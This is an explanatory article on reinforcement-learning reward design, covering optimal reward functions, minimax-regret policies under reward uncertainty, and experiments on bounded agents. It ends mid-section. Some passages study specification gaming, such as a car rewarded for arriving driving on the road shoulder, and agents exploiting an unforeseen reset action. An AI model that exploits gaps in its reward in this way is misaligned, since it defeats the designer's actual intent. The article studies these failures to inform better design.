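# Optimal reward design across environments and minimax-regret policies under reward uncertainty

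## Rewards, policies and the two things a designer may not know

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward, a numerical signal, as it can. Reward design is the study of how to decide what earns reward, and how much. It is difficult for two separate reasons. The designer may not know which environment the agent will work in, and she may not know how to turn what she wants into numbers.

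Researchers have developed two methods in response. Satinder Singh and colleagues define the best reward function as the one whose agent scores highest by the designer's own measure, on average over the environments it may meet. The minimax regret criterion leaves the reward function open and is used to compare policies, or rules for acting. The designer chooses the policy whose worst shortfall from the best achievable result is smallest, over every reward function or environment they still consider possible. Both methods model the agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process.

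### A robot on six squares

Picture a fenced garden of six squares and a robot that waters vegetables.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| A: shed (start) | B: flower bed | C: vegetable patch |
| D: path | E: path | F: path |

The squares are the *states* of the process. At each time step the robot takes one of five *actions*: it moves one square north, south, east or west, or stays put. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, for every state and action. For now every move succeeds, except that a move into the fence leaves the robot where it was. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

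The *reward function* r(s, a) assigns a number to each action a in each state s. Here a step earns 1 if the robot begins it on the vegetable patch, −1 if it begins it on the flower bed, and 0 otherwise. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step from now and 0.81 if two steps from now.

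A *policy* π assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. Its *value* in a state, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it, is the discounted reward that an agent can expect to accumulate from there if it follows the policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

One policy crosses the flower bed, from A through B to C, and stays at C. Another follows the path, from A through D, E and F to C, and also stays there. Their values are easiest to find by working backwards, since the value of a state equals the reward for the current step plus the discounted value of the next state. A robot that stays on C for ever has V(C) = 1 + 0.9 × V(C), so V(C) = 10. Under the crossing policy, V(B) = −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and V(A) = 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The path policy avoids the flowers but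 reaches the vegetables two steps later, so its value from A is 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.561. With these rewards, crossing is the optimal policy.

Square B has a reward of −1 but a value of 8, because the rewards that can be reached through it more than make up for the loss. Reward and value are different quantities, but a person who has to supply the numbers can easily mix them up.

### Counting visits

The same values come out of a different sum. Instead of adding up reward step by step, one can ask how often the policy takes each action in each state, count later visits for less, and multiply each count by the reward that goes with it. These counts are the policy's *visitation frequencies*:

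$$f^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, \mathbf{1}\{s_t = s,\ a_t = a\}\right]$$

The symbol **1**{…} equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In the garden, each policy uses only one action per square, so a single number per square is enough.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | E | F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the bed | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
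| Take the path | 1 | 0 | 6.561 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 10 |

The crossing robot stands on B at step one, which counts 0.9, and on C from step two onwards, which counts 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1. Each row adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10. (Some authors rescale the numbers to add up to one, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does; nothing of substance changes.) The value of a policy from the starting state is then

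$$V^{\pi} = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, f^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{f}^{\pi}$$

This is the dot product of two lists, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For the crossing policy it gives (−1 × 0.9) + (1 × 8.1) = 7.2, as before. This formula adds up the same rewards as the first one, but by place instead of by time.

A policy can be recovered from its frequencies. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, divide f(s, a) by the total frequency of state s to get the probability of taking action a in that state. In states that the agent never reaches, the policy can be chosen arbitrarily. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) restates a theorem of Martin Puterman's that the correspondence between policies and frequencies runs both ways.

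A list of numbers is a possible set of visit frequencies only if each square's frequency equals the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow of visits into it. For C under the crossing policy, 0.9 units flow in from B and 8.1 from C itself, which gives C a frequency of 0.9 × (0.9 + 8.1) = 8.1. These conditions are linear equations, and *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the frequencies satisfying them form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Finding an optimal policy therefore amounts to maximising a linear function over this polytope, which standard linear-programming software can do.

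The formula also separates two contributions. The environment determines which lists **f** are possible. The list **r** comes from whoever wrote the reward function.

### The designer's objective and the agent's reward

In the garden example so far, the same reward function has measured how well the robot did and been what the robot tried to maximise. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) separates these roles. The *designer's objective* is the measure by which the designer judges the agent. The *agent's reward* is the function the agent pursues, and the designer may choose it freely.

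Standard reinforcement learning uses one reward function for both the designer's goals and the agent's, and there are decent reasons for this. One is the "reward hypothesis" of Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. If that is right, the obvious approach is to write the goal as a reward and give it to the agent. Another reason is that using one function simplifies design. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, describe the assumption that the two sets of goals coincide as a powerful and simple constraint on design. A designer who drops it has to search for a separate reward function for the agent, and she should have some reason to expect that the search will help.

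The usual textbook picture, in which reward comes from a "critic" in the environment, has probably helped to hide the choice. Sorg points out that such critics rarely exist and that designers build them along with the rest of the machine. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, make a similar point about animals, whose reward signals all arise inside the body, for example in the dopamine system. On this view, evolution is the designer, reproductive success (fitness) is its objective, and hunger and curiosity are part of the reward. Sorg's engineering example is a chess program whose designer cares only about winning. A reward that comes only once a game gives the program little to learn from, so she may add a reward for taking the opponent's queen. The program then pursues something she does not value for its own sake.

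The two functions need not have the same form. In the framework of Singh and colleagues, the designer's objective assigns a score to a whole history of interaction and may be any function of it. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) stress in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the discount factor belongs to the agent and is not part of fitness. Their simulated animals learn with γ = 0.99, while their fitness is the amount of food eaten in a lifetime. The owner of the garden could likewise count the vegetables in September without discounting, whatever γ the robot uses.

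Some objectives cannot be expressed as a standard reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward that depends only on present circumstances, not on earlier history. Suppose there are two states and two actions, and Alice wants Bob to use each action in exactly one state. Two policies satisfy her. But any reward that makes both of them optimal makes both actions optimal in both states, so Bob does equally well by repeating one action everywhere, which Alice wanted to rule out. Abel and colleagues also sampled sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, and under nearly every condition they tried, some of the sets could not be expressed. Adding information to the state, such as Bob's previous action, can remove the obstacle, so the problem lies partly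 in what the state leaves out.

### Two kinds of ignorance

The designer of the garden robot may not know the weather. Rain softens the flower bed, so half of the robot's attempts to leave it fail. This changes which frequencies are possible, although the reward function stays the same. The crossing policy now spends more of its discounted time on B (1.636 instead of 0.9) and less on C (7.364 instead of 8.1). Its value falls from 7.2 to about 5.73, below the path's 6.561, so the path is now the better route.

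This is ignorance about the environment, and the robot can often overcome it by crossing the bed a few times and keeping count. The planning agents that Sorg and colleagues built learn this way. To estimate the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another, they divide the number of times it did by the number of times they took the action there. In one of the experiments by Singh and colleagues, each simulated world has food in one corner and water in another. Their positions vary between worlds but stay fixed for the agent's lifetime, so the agent can find them by exploring, although the designer cannot know them when she chooses the reward.

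The designer can describe what she does not know by a probability distribution over target environments, those in which the agent is meant to do well. Sorg observes that this is equivalent to a single environment that begins with a hidden coin toss to decide whether the garden is wet or dry. Learning from experience has limits, since a short-lived agent may never gather enough of it, and some facts, such as where a cliff edge is, are dangerous to discover by trial.

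Now suppose the weather is reliably dry, but the designer is unsure how much she cares about the flowers. Let w be the penalty for a step on the bed, which she set to 1 only because she had to choose a number. Crossing is worth 8.1 − 0.9w, and the path is worth 6.561 whatever w is. The two are equal at w = 1.71, so the robot should cross if w is lower and go round if it is higher.

More experience does not help here. If the robot crosses the bed a thousand times and records a reward of −1 each time, it has accurate evidence of the number the designer typed in, but none about whether that number was right. Regan and Boutilier call the observability of reward "a convenient fiction often assumed in the RL literature", except where performance has a simple objective measure. A *proxy reward* is a reward the designer wrote as a stand-in for an objective she could not state exactly, and the agent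 sees only the proxy.

Regan and Boutilier give three reasons why the reward numbers are hard to supply. People find it very hard to say precisely how strongly they prefer one thing to another. They also have to do so for every state and action, which means thirty entries even in the six-square garden. And they confuse reward with long-term value, so a sensible person asked whether square B is good or bad might answer either way. A designer may also leave something out. Sorg describes one who punishes a self-driving car for crashing and rewards it for arriving, then finds that it drives on the shoulder because the reward doesn't penalize that.

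Evidence about the objective has to come from people. It may be bounds that an expert is willing to state, answers to questions, or observations of how someone behaves. Each piece of evidence rules out some reward functions, and those that remain make up the *feasible reward set*. If the garden's owner can say only that w is between 0 and 4, the set contains one reward function for every number in that range.

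Both kinds of ignorance can also occur together. When a robot moves to a garden with a pond, the environment is unfamiliar and, if nobody thought about ponds, no reward has been assigned to them.

### Three ways to choose a policy

A designer who has listed the possible reward functions or environments still needs a rule for choosing among policies. The definitions below are written for reward functions, but the same rules apply to environments.

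*Expected-reward maximisation* assigns a probability to each possibility and chooses the policy with the highest average value. Value is linear in **r**, so if only the reward is uncertain and the agent will learn nothing more about it, this is equivalent to solving the process once with the average reward function.

*Maximin* uses no probabilities. It chooses the policy whose lowest value over the feasible reward set is highest.

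A policy's *regret* under a given reward function is the best policy's value minus its own. If w is really 3, crossing the bed is worth 5.4 and taking the path is worth 6.561, so a robot that crosses has a regret of about 1.16. A *minimax-regret policy* keeps the largest regret across all the possible reward functions as small as it can be.

In 2009, Singh and colleagues introduced optimal rewards in a paper for cognitive scientists, as an account of where animals' rewards come from. The same year, Regan and Boutilier applied minimax regret to uncertain rewards in Markov decision processes, drawing on decision analysis and the problem of questioning users about their preferences. The two papers arose separately, and neither cites the other. Two years later, Sorg mentioned Regan and Boutilier in a passage on how designers misjudge their own preferences, then set the problem aside by assuming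 that the designer knows what she wants. Regan and Boutilier had made the opposite simplification by assuming that the designer knows the transition probabilities exactly but is unsure what she wants.

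## Singh and colleagues' definition of the best reward function

Suppose a firm sells the watering robot for use in a thousand gardens that its engineers will never see. The engineers install the same reward function in every robot, and each robot learns in the garden where it ends up. They want the reward function that leads to the best average harvest across the gardens. Singh and colleagues formulated this kind of choice as an optimisation problem in their 2009 paper and widened their definition of the best reward function a year later.

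### The definition, symbol by symbol

| Symbol | Meaning | For the garden robot |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent: its learning algorithm and all the settings, but not its reward | A robot that learns by trial and error |
| R_A | The reward functions the designer will consider for that agent | Every way of scoring beds, paths and patches between −1 and 1 |
| P(E) | A probability distribution over target environments E | How common each garden layout is among the customers |
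| h | The history of one lifetime: everything the agent observes and does | The log of one summer |
| F(h) | Fitness, Singh and colleagues' name for the designer's objective: one number for the whole history | Vegetables harvested by September |

A(r_A) stands for the agent equipped with the reward function r_A, and ⟨A(r_A), E⟩ for its interaction with environment E. Since chance plays a part, the interaction yields a probability distribution over histories. The optimal reward function is

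$$r_A^{*} = \arg\max_{r_A \in \mathcal{R}_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P(E)}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\, E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. An agent with one candidate reward function lives a whole life in one environment, and F assigns that life a score. The inner average is over the randomness within a life, and the outer average is over environments. The "arg max" is the candidate with the highest resulting average.

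In 2009 Singh and colleagues assumed that every environment was a Markov decision process and that reward depended on the agent's current state. Their 2010 version drops both assumptions, so a reward may depend on the agent's whole past, such as how long ago it last tried an action. They add that their arguments require only reward functions that give an agent an advantage over others, not the true optimum.

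The definition holds the agent fixed, including its learning rate. The best reward for one agent may therefore be a poor one for another that learns differently. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) confirmed in computational experiments that people can overfit a reward function to a learning algorithm and its settings.

### Two searches, one inside the other

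The designer finishes searching over reward functions before any customer switches on a robot, and the agent then searches over policies within a single lifetime, using whatever reward function it has.

In Singh and colleagues' two grid worlds the agent's search is *Q-learning*. The agent keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, which brings a reward r and a new state s′, it adjusts one entry:

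$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\,\big]$$

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it acts at random so that it keeps exploring.

To score one reward function, Singh and colleagues sampled an environment, reset the table to values near zero, ran a full lifetime and recorded the fitness. They averaged the fitness over many lifetimes, repeated this for a coarse grid of α and ε, and used the best average as the reward function's score. This is slow, since even one lifetime per candidate takes 243 million steps in total in the first experiment below. Later researchers looked for methods that needed less computation.

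### What the definition guarantees

The *fitness-based reward* is the designer's objective translated directly into reward, so its total over a lifetime equals the fitness of that lifetime. If fitness counts offspring, the reward is 1 at each birth and 0 otherwise. Standard practice would give the agent this reward, and under the 2010 definition R_A must include it.

The guarantee follows from the definition of r\*. Let J(r) be the expected fitness of the agent with reward function r. Then J(r\*) ≥ J(r) for every r in R_A. The fitness-based reward r_F is in R_A, so J(r\*) ≥ J(r_F).

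The proof uses no facts about the agent. Sorg points out that it holds even if the agent and the designer add up rewards differently, for example if only the agent discounts. But it doesn't establish the size of the gain, which can be zero. Whether the gain is positive depends mostly on the agent's limitations.

The guarantee also covers only the average. For example, suppose half the gardens are dry and half are wet. One reward function leads to a harvest of 60 in both, while another leads to 100 in dry gardens and 30 in wet ones, an average of 65. The second is optimal, even though wet gardens produce half as much as they would under the first.

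There is no guarantee for environments outside P(E). Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for rewards that help agents learn small puzzles with keys and doors. On one of the puzzles used in the search, agents with the selected reward had an average success rate of 0.829 over training. Metoyer then added a free action that reset the agent's internal needs, and the selected reward happened to reinforce this action. The average fell to 0.136, below the 0.286 that agents reached with the puzzle's own reward alone. The search had never included such an action, so it could not have selected against rewards that reinforced it.

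A designer also has only estimates of J, and the highest of many noisy estimates is likely to be too high. Metoyer retested the three best candidates from an evolutionary search on fresh random seeds, and all three scored lower, with the best falling from 0.707 to 0.587. But the three best from a plain random search scored higher on retesting, so lucky selection may not fully explain the drops.

### One environment with a hidden draw

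Sorg's version of the problem has a single environment and no P(E), which the hidden coin toss described earlier makes just as general. To see why, let M be the merged environment, whose opening draw selects Eᵢ with probability pᵢ. The probability of a history h in M is the weighted sum of its probabilities in the separate environments, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{M}[F(h)] = \sum_h F(h) \sum_i p_i \Pr(h \mid A(r), E_i) = \sum_i p_i\, \mathbb{E}_{E_i}[F(h)]$$

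Each reward function has the same expected fitness in both formulations, and the same one comes out best.

The merged environment is usually not Markov from the agent's point of view. A robot that got stuck on the flower bed an hour ago has evidence that its garden is wet, even if nothing it senses now shows this. Sorg therefore treats the whole history as the state. The equivalence also depends on averaging performance across gardens. A designer who cares about the worst garden has to keep the gardens separate, because the average doesn't show in which of them the robot did badly.

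### Thirst in a world where only food counts

In Hungry-Thirsty, Singh and colleagues' first experiment, food is in one corner of a six-by-six grid and water is in another. Barriers divide the grid into four connected rooms. Eating ends hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to fitness. Drinking ends thirst, which returns with probability 0.1 at every later step, so a drink prevents thirst for about ten steps. Drinking adds nothing to fitness itself, but the agent cannot eat while thirsty.

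Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 candidate rewards, which depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The candidates included fitness-based rewards with any two values, one for being hungry and one for not being hungry, and "simple" fitness-based rewards, which give some reward for not being hungry and zero otherwise.

The simple reward functions did very badly. Singh and colleagues presume that this is because their rewards are never negative. The table of estimates starts near zero. If the reward for a hungry step is −0.05, the estimates for actions that lead nowhere sink towards −0.05/(1 − 0.99) = −5. Untried actions, whose estimates are still near zero, then look better, so the agent explores them, which it wouldn't be pushed to do without negative rewards.

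The best reward function had these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The difference between the two entries in the top row, 0.04, is the penalty for thirst. Singh and colleagues leave out the bottom row because the agent is almost always hungry. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, and performance peaked sharply at a penalty of about 0.04. Some other reward functions kept the agent free of thirst for much longer, but they rewarded this so heavily that the agent ate too seldom.

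The fitness-based rewards were among the 3,240 candidates, so the winner was bound to do at least as well as they did. The experiment adds information about the form of the winning reward. It includes a penalty for thirst, which appears nowhere in the definition of fitness, and the size of that penalty has to be about right.

People find that size hard to guess. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes Hungry-Thirsty as a test-bed in which practitioners have struggled to specify good rewards, and uses it to study how 11 people choose between reward functions.

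### Opening boxes before there is any food

The other grid world, Boxes, has the same layout, with boxes in two of the four corners, which gives six possible environments. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box stays half-open for one step, and the agent must eat during that step because the food escapes once the box is fully open. An open box closes with probability 0.1 per step. Each meal adds 1 to fitness.

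Singh and colleagues evaluated about 54,000 reward functions, which depended on hunger and on the state of the boxes. In the *constant* condition, agents lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contained food. In the *step* condition they lived for 20,000 steps, and there was no food at all in the first half. The search produced these rewards:

| State | Constant: best | Constant: best fitness-based | Step: best | Step: best fitness-based |
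|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

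In both conditions, the best reward function gives a hungry agent a higher reward when a box is half-open than in the other hungry states, although opening a box does not feed the agent. This reward is positive in the constant condition and only less negative in the step condition, at −0.01 instead of −0.05.

That small difference matters a great deal in the first half of the step condition. Under the fitness-based reward, the agent earns −0.01 on every step there whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn about boxes. An agent with the best reward learns to find and open them during this period. When food appears at step 10,000, it starts eating at nearly its full rate, while the agent with the fitness-based reward still has to discover that opening boxes leads to food.

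The winning agents also ran back and forth between the boxes. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, and walking to the other box takes fewer, so running is usually better than waiting. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly stayed near one box until it closed.

Boxes was designed at least partly to produce this result. Singh and colleagues chose the closing probability so that running would be worthwhile, and chose which reward values to try after experimenting with rewards in the same worlds. The result shows that a search can find a reward for opening boxes, but not how often something similar would happen in untuned worlds.

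### Shared regularities and local ones

Based on the two experiments, Singh and colleagues claim that an optimal reward function captures what the target environments have in common, while the values an agent learns during its life capture what is particular to its own environment. The reward penalises thirst because water helps in every Hungry-Thirsty world, but each agent has to learn the route because the water's position varies. One agent whose policy they printed had learned to go up and down the corridor between food and water, and its choices in the rooms it seldom visited were mostly random.

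Their design partly guaranteed this division. None of the candidate rewards could refer to location, so only the learned values could store where the food was. The experimenters also supplied hunger, thirst and the state of the boxes as inputs to the reward, so the search could find the signs and sizes of the rewards but could not discover that thirst was relevant. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) also notes that the 2009 search used predefined features.

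Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, tested the claim with a much more flexible reward function, a neural network that receives the agent's whole history. In one environment, the agent could collect three objects, A, B and C, whose values were fixed within a lifetime but varied between lifetimes. A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward always discouraged collecting B, since it was never worth having. It encouraged the agent to try A and C once each and then keep returning to the better one.

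This supports the first half of the claim, because the reward reflected what held in every lifetime. It complicates the second half, because a reward function with access to the history can also respond to what the agent has found in its present lifetime, such as that A is good this time. That local knowledge then no longer has to be stored in the learned values. When Zheng and colleagues withheld the history, performance dropped sharply.

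They also gave the learned reward to new agents. It still worked when they swapped the meaning of the movement actions or added diagonal moves, and when the new agents used Q-learning instead of the algorithm they had trained the reward for. They say this is because a reward conveys what to do, while a policy conveys how to do it. On the original task, though, an agent that inherited a trained policy did better than one that inherited the reward and had to learn from scratch.

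Metoyer's evidence on new tasks is mixed too. The candidate rewards in that search were for general events, such as picking something up or opening a door, and Metoyer selected them on two puzzles. On a third puzzle, the best one gave an average success rate of 0.457, against 0.004 for the puzzle's own reward. But a hand-designed reward that singled out the right key and the locked door reached 0.768. The two search puzzles each involved a short chain of a key and a door, whereas the third had several doors. Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that agents collected their only reward for opening a door before they reached the door that mattered. If so, the search found a reward that fit what its two puzzles had in common but did not fully fit the third.

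In evolutionary simulations, births and deaths select the reward functions, replacing the designer's explicit search. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, simulated agents that gain energy by eating and lose it by moving. Each agent inherits its parent's reward function with small mutations and learns its behaviour from scratch. A positive reward for food evolved in all five runs. The reward for movement became strongly positive in two runs and slightly negative in the other three, although the environment followed the same rules each time. Where food was very easy to get, hardly any clear preference evolved.

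So there may be several good reward functions for one distribution of environments, with opposite signs on some of their terms. The equation allows for ties, but a search that reports one winner conceals them. (Evolution can also get stuck on a mediocre solution, so the split does not prove that both kinds of reward were equally fit.)

In a later paper, *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, the same researchers (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) added harmful pits to the world. Touching a pit took 10 units of energy from an agent. In all five runs in which the population survived, the agents evolved a reward for being near the pits. Food tended to pile up around them, and a well-fed agent could survive a fall, which Kanagawa and Doya suspect made the risk worth taking. The evolved reward fitted this regularity of the environment, whereas a designer going by common sense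 would probably have penalized being near the pits.

When predators replaced pits, the results varied. Prey in most runs came to dislike the sight of a predator, but in two of the five runs most prey were attracted to it, and also strongly attracted to other prey. In one run the researchers traced two lineages that lived side by side for millions of steps, one relying mainly on groups and the other on individual escape. The definition fits this case less well because it assumes a fixed P(E), while each prey animal's environment includes other prey and predators whose rewards are also evolving. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) concludes that fitness, and therefore the optimal reward, keeps changing in such a setting.

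### Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation

Psychologists call an animal's behaviour extrinsically motivated if it acts for a particular outcome, such as food, and intrinsically motivated if it acts for the sake of the activity itself. In the standard example of intrinsic motivation, Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without any outside reward. Two observations count against the explanation, in the tradition of Clark Hull's drive theory, that such activities become rewarding because the animal has learned to associate them with food or another basic need. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to form the association. Exploration also stays rewarding without further pairing with food, whereas learned rewards fade.

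Singh and colleagues conclude that the reward for exploring or playing is built in, just like the reward for eating. They argue that both rewards exist because they raised fitness across many environments, and that they differ only in how directly they do so. Sex leads to reproduction more directly than childhood play does, but both are only predictors of reproductive success. More generally, they write that "there are no hard and fast features that distinguish" intrinsic from extrinsic motivation.

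Their own labels show how hard it is to separate extrinsic from intrinsic reward. The 2009 paper calls the reward for water extrinsic and the reward for opening boxes intrinsic, yet in these worlds neither drinking nor opening a box adds to fitness, and the agent has to do each before it can eat. This supports the view that the two kinds of reward lie on a continuum. It also means that "play" only loosely describes opening boxes, except in the foodless half of the step condition, where opening them has no immediate use. No candidate reward in either world could reward novelty as such.

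Zheng and colleagues found something closer to curiosity. In another of their worlds, an invisible goal stayed in one place during each of the agent's lifetimes but moved between them. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal. Nobody had programmed this bonus for novelty. It emerged because exploring was the only way to find the goal, which fits Singh and colleagues' account of where such motives come from.

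Others accept the evolutionary starting point but still separate intrinsic from extrinsic motivations. *What are intrinsic motivations?* defines extrinsic motivations as those that guide the learning of behaviour that directly increases fitness, and intrinsic motivations as those that drive an animal to acquire knowledge and skills. By this definition, opening empty boxes is intrinsically motivated because it builds a skill for later, and drinking is not. The experiments cannot decide between the two views, because both are compatible with the same table of rewards. The views differ over whether to classify a motive by its distance from fitness or by its function.

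For Singh and colleagues, exploration is rewarding only because it raises fitness. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026) reverses this order. It makes a single objective such as exploration primary, which an intrinsic reward can implement, and treats thirst as a temporary drive that keeps the animal able to explore. Hungry-Thirsty doesn't help decide which order is right, because the experimenters chose food as the measure of fitness before the search began.

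## Why a limited agent can do better with a reward its designer does not share

Sorg and colleagues argue that when an optimal reward function does better than the designer's own objective, it does so because the agent is limited. A *bounded agent* is one whose lifetime, memory, model or planning depth keeps it from behaving optimally, and a well-chosen reward can partly make up for these limits. This isn't obvious because, as Sorg notes, an agent that is poor at maximising the designer's objective will usually be poor at maximising other rewards too.

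Suppose, for example, that the garden robot plans only three steps ahead. On each square, it makes the first move of the plan with the highest total discounted reward over those three steps, choosing at random among ties. From the shed, crossing the flower bed means one step on A, one on B and one on C, for a total of 0 − 0.9 + 0.81 = −0.09. Every other first move has a total of 0, because the path to the vegetables is too long for a three-step plan. So the robot wanders between A and D until it happens to step onto E, where the vegetables are close enough to be included in its plan. The robot's value from the shed is about 3.0, compared with 7.2 for crossing.

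If the designer removes the flower penalty from the robot's reward but still counts it in their own, the plan through the bed is worth 0.81 to the robot, so it crosses and earns the full 7.2 by the designer's measure. A robot that plans four steps ahead would gain nothing from this change, since −0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 is positive and it would cross even with the penalty.

### Comparing four agents

Sorg generalizes the argument by comparing four agents. Each is the best agent a designer could find under certain restrictions, as judged by the designer's objective.

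| | Designs the designer can afford to run | All conceivable designs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward is the designer's objective | LO (limited, objective) | UO (unlimited, objective) |
| Reward chosen from a permitted set | LR (limited, designed reward) | UR (unlimited, designed reward) |

J denotes an agent's expected score. Moving right in the table enlarges the set of designs, and moving down enlarges the set of rewards, provided the permitted rewards include the designer's objective. Enlarging a set cannot make its best option worse, so LO scores no higher than UO or LR, and neither UO nor LR scores higher than UR.

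UO and UR are in fact equal. Whatever its reward, an agent amounts to a rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next action. "All conceivable designs" includes every such rule, so the search for UO already finds the one with the highest score. A different reward could only lead to another rule from the same collection. Hence

$$J_{LO} \;\le\; J_{LR} \;\le\; J_{UR} = J_{UO}$$

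In 2010, Sorg and colleagues conjectured that a designed reward brings no gain when the agent is unbounded, and Sorg's dissertation stated this outright a year later. The difference between LO and UO is how much the designer loses because of the agent's limits. A designed reward may recover all, part or none of that loss. The inequalities don't determine which, so the claim that LR often beats LO is based on experiments.

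The experiments test something slightly narrower. They compare two rewards for one agent with fixed settings, without searching for the best feasible design in either case, so some of the gain might also come from tuning the agent. Sorg and colleagues examined this in Acrobot, a standard test in which a two-link arm must swing its tip above a line using torque only at the elbow. The agent approximates its value estimates on a grid, and they varied the grid's resolution. Adding a reward for the tip's height helped at every resolution except the coarsest, and from many starting points it helped more than further tuning of the resolution did.

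### Worms, fish and the time left to learn

Sorg's main example, Fish-or-Bait, limits the agent's lifetime. One corner of a six-by-six grid has an endless supply of worms, and another has an endless supply of fish. The agent can eat a worm where it finds it, or carry it past some barriers and use it to catch a fish. It can carry only one worm, so if it eats that worm on the way, it has no bait. The designer's objective adds up 0.04 for each worm eaten and 1.0 for each fish over the agent's lifetime.

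The agent learns by Q-learning and takes a random action one time in ten. Its reward consists of three numbers between −1 and 1: one for having just eaten a fish, one for having just eaten a worm, and one for all other times. Sorg searched for the best three numbers separately for each lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

| Lifetime in steps | Reward for a worm | Reward for a fish | What the agent does |
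|---|---|---|---|
| Below 12,000 | Small and positive | None | Eats worms |
| 12,000 to 25,000 | Strongly positive | Strongly negative | Eats worms |
| 26,000 and above | Strongly negative | Strongly positive | Catches fish |

The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. In a shorter life it has no time to catch fish regularly, so the reward for doing so hardly matters. In a somewhat longer life it can learn to fish, but too late to make the effort worthwhile. The best reward then punishes the agent for catching a fish, to discourage it from learning, even though the designer values a fish as much as 25 worms.

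Rough arithmetic shows why the change comes at 26,000 steps. Eating a worm on every step of a life that long would earn 1,040. An agent that starts fishing at step 12,000 has 14,000 steps left, so it needs a fish about every 13.5 steps to match this. At the same pace, a life of 20,000 steps would yield about 590 from fish, compared with 800 from worms. Both agents also waste some steps on random moves. From 26,000 steps the signs reverse, and the penalty for eating worms stops the agent from eating its bait.

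For comparison, Sorg gave the same learner the designer's objective as its reward. Adding a constant to all three rewards leaves the designer's preferences unchanged but affects early exploration, so Sorg chose the best constant for each lifetime. With this reward, the agent did not switch to fishing until lifetimes reached 40,000 steps. In lifetimes between 26,000 and 40,000 steps it kept eating worms, although the same learner could have earned more from fish.

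The designed reward led to a higher return at every lifetime length. Its advantage was small up to 25,000 steps, rose sharply at 26,000 and levelled off at about 450 from 40,000. This makes sense if both agents then fish at the same rate but one started earlier. Sorg acknowledges that the comparison doesn't cover every way of encoding the designer's preferences, so a better encoding might have narrowed the difference.

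The best reward also depends on how the agent explores. With more frequent random actions, the agent is more likely to eat the worm before it reaches the fish. This makes fishing harder to learn, so the agent needs a longer lifetime for it to be worthwhile. Even with the same exploration, world and designer, the best reward for each food changes sign between lifetimes of 25,000 and 26,000 steps.

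### Searching for worms that move

Sorg and colleagues also studied agents that live long enough but plan or perceive badly. Their foraging world has three corridors that join at the left and end in walls at the right. A single worm lies at the end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer measures success by the number of worms the agent eats.

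The agent estimates transition probabilities from experience and uses them to plan H steps ahead:

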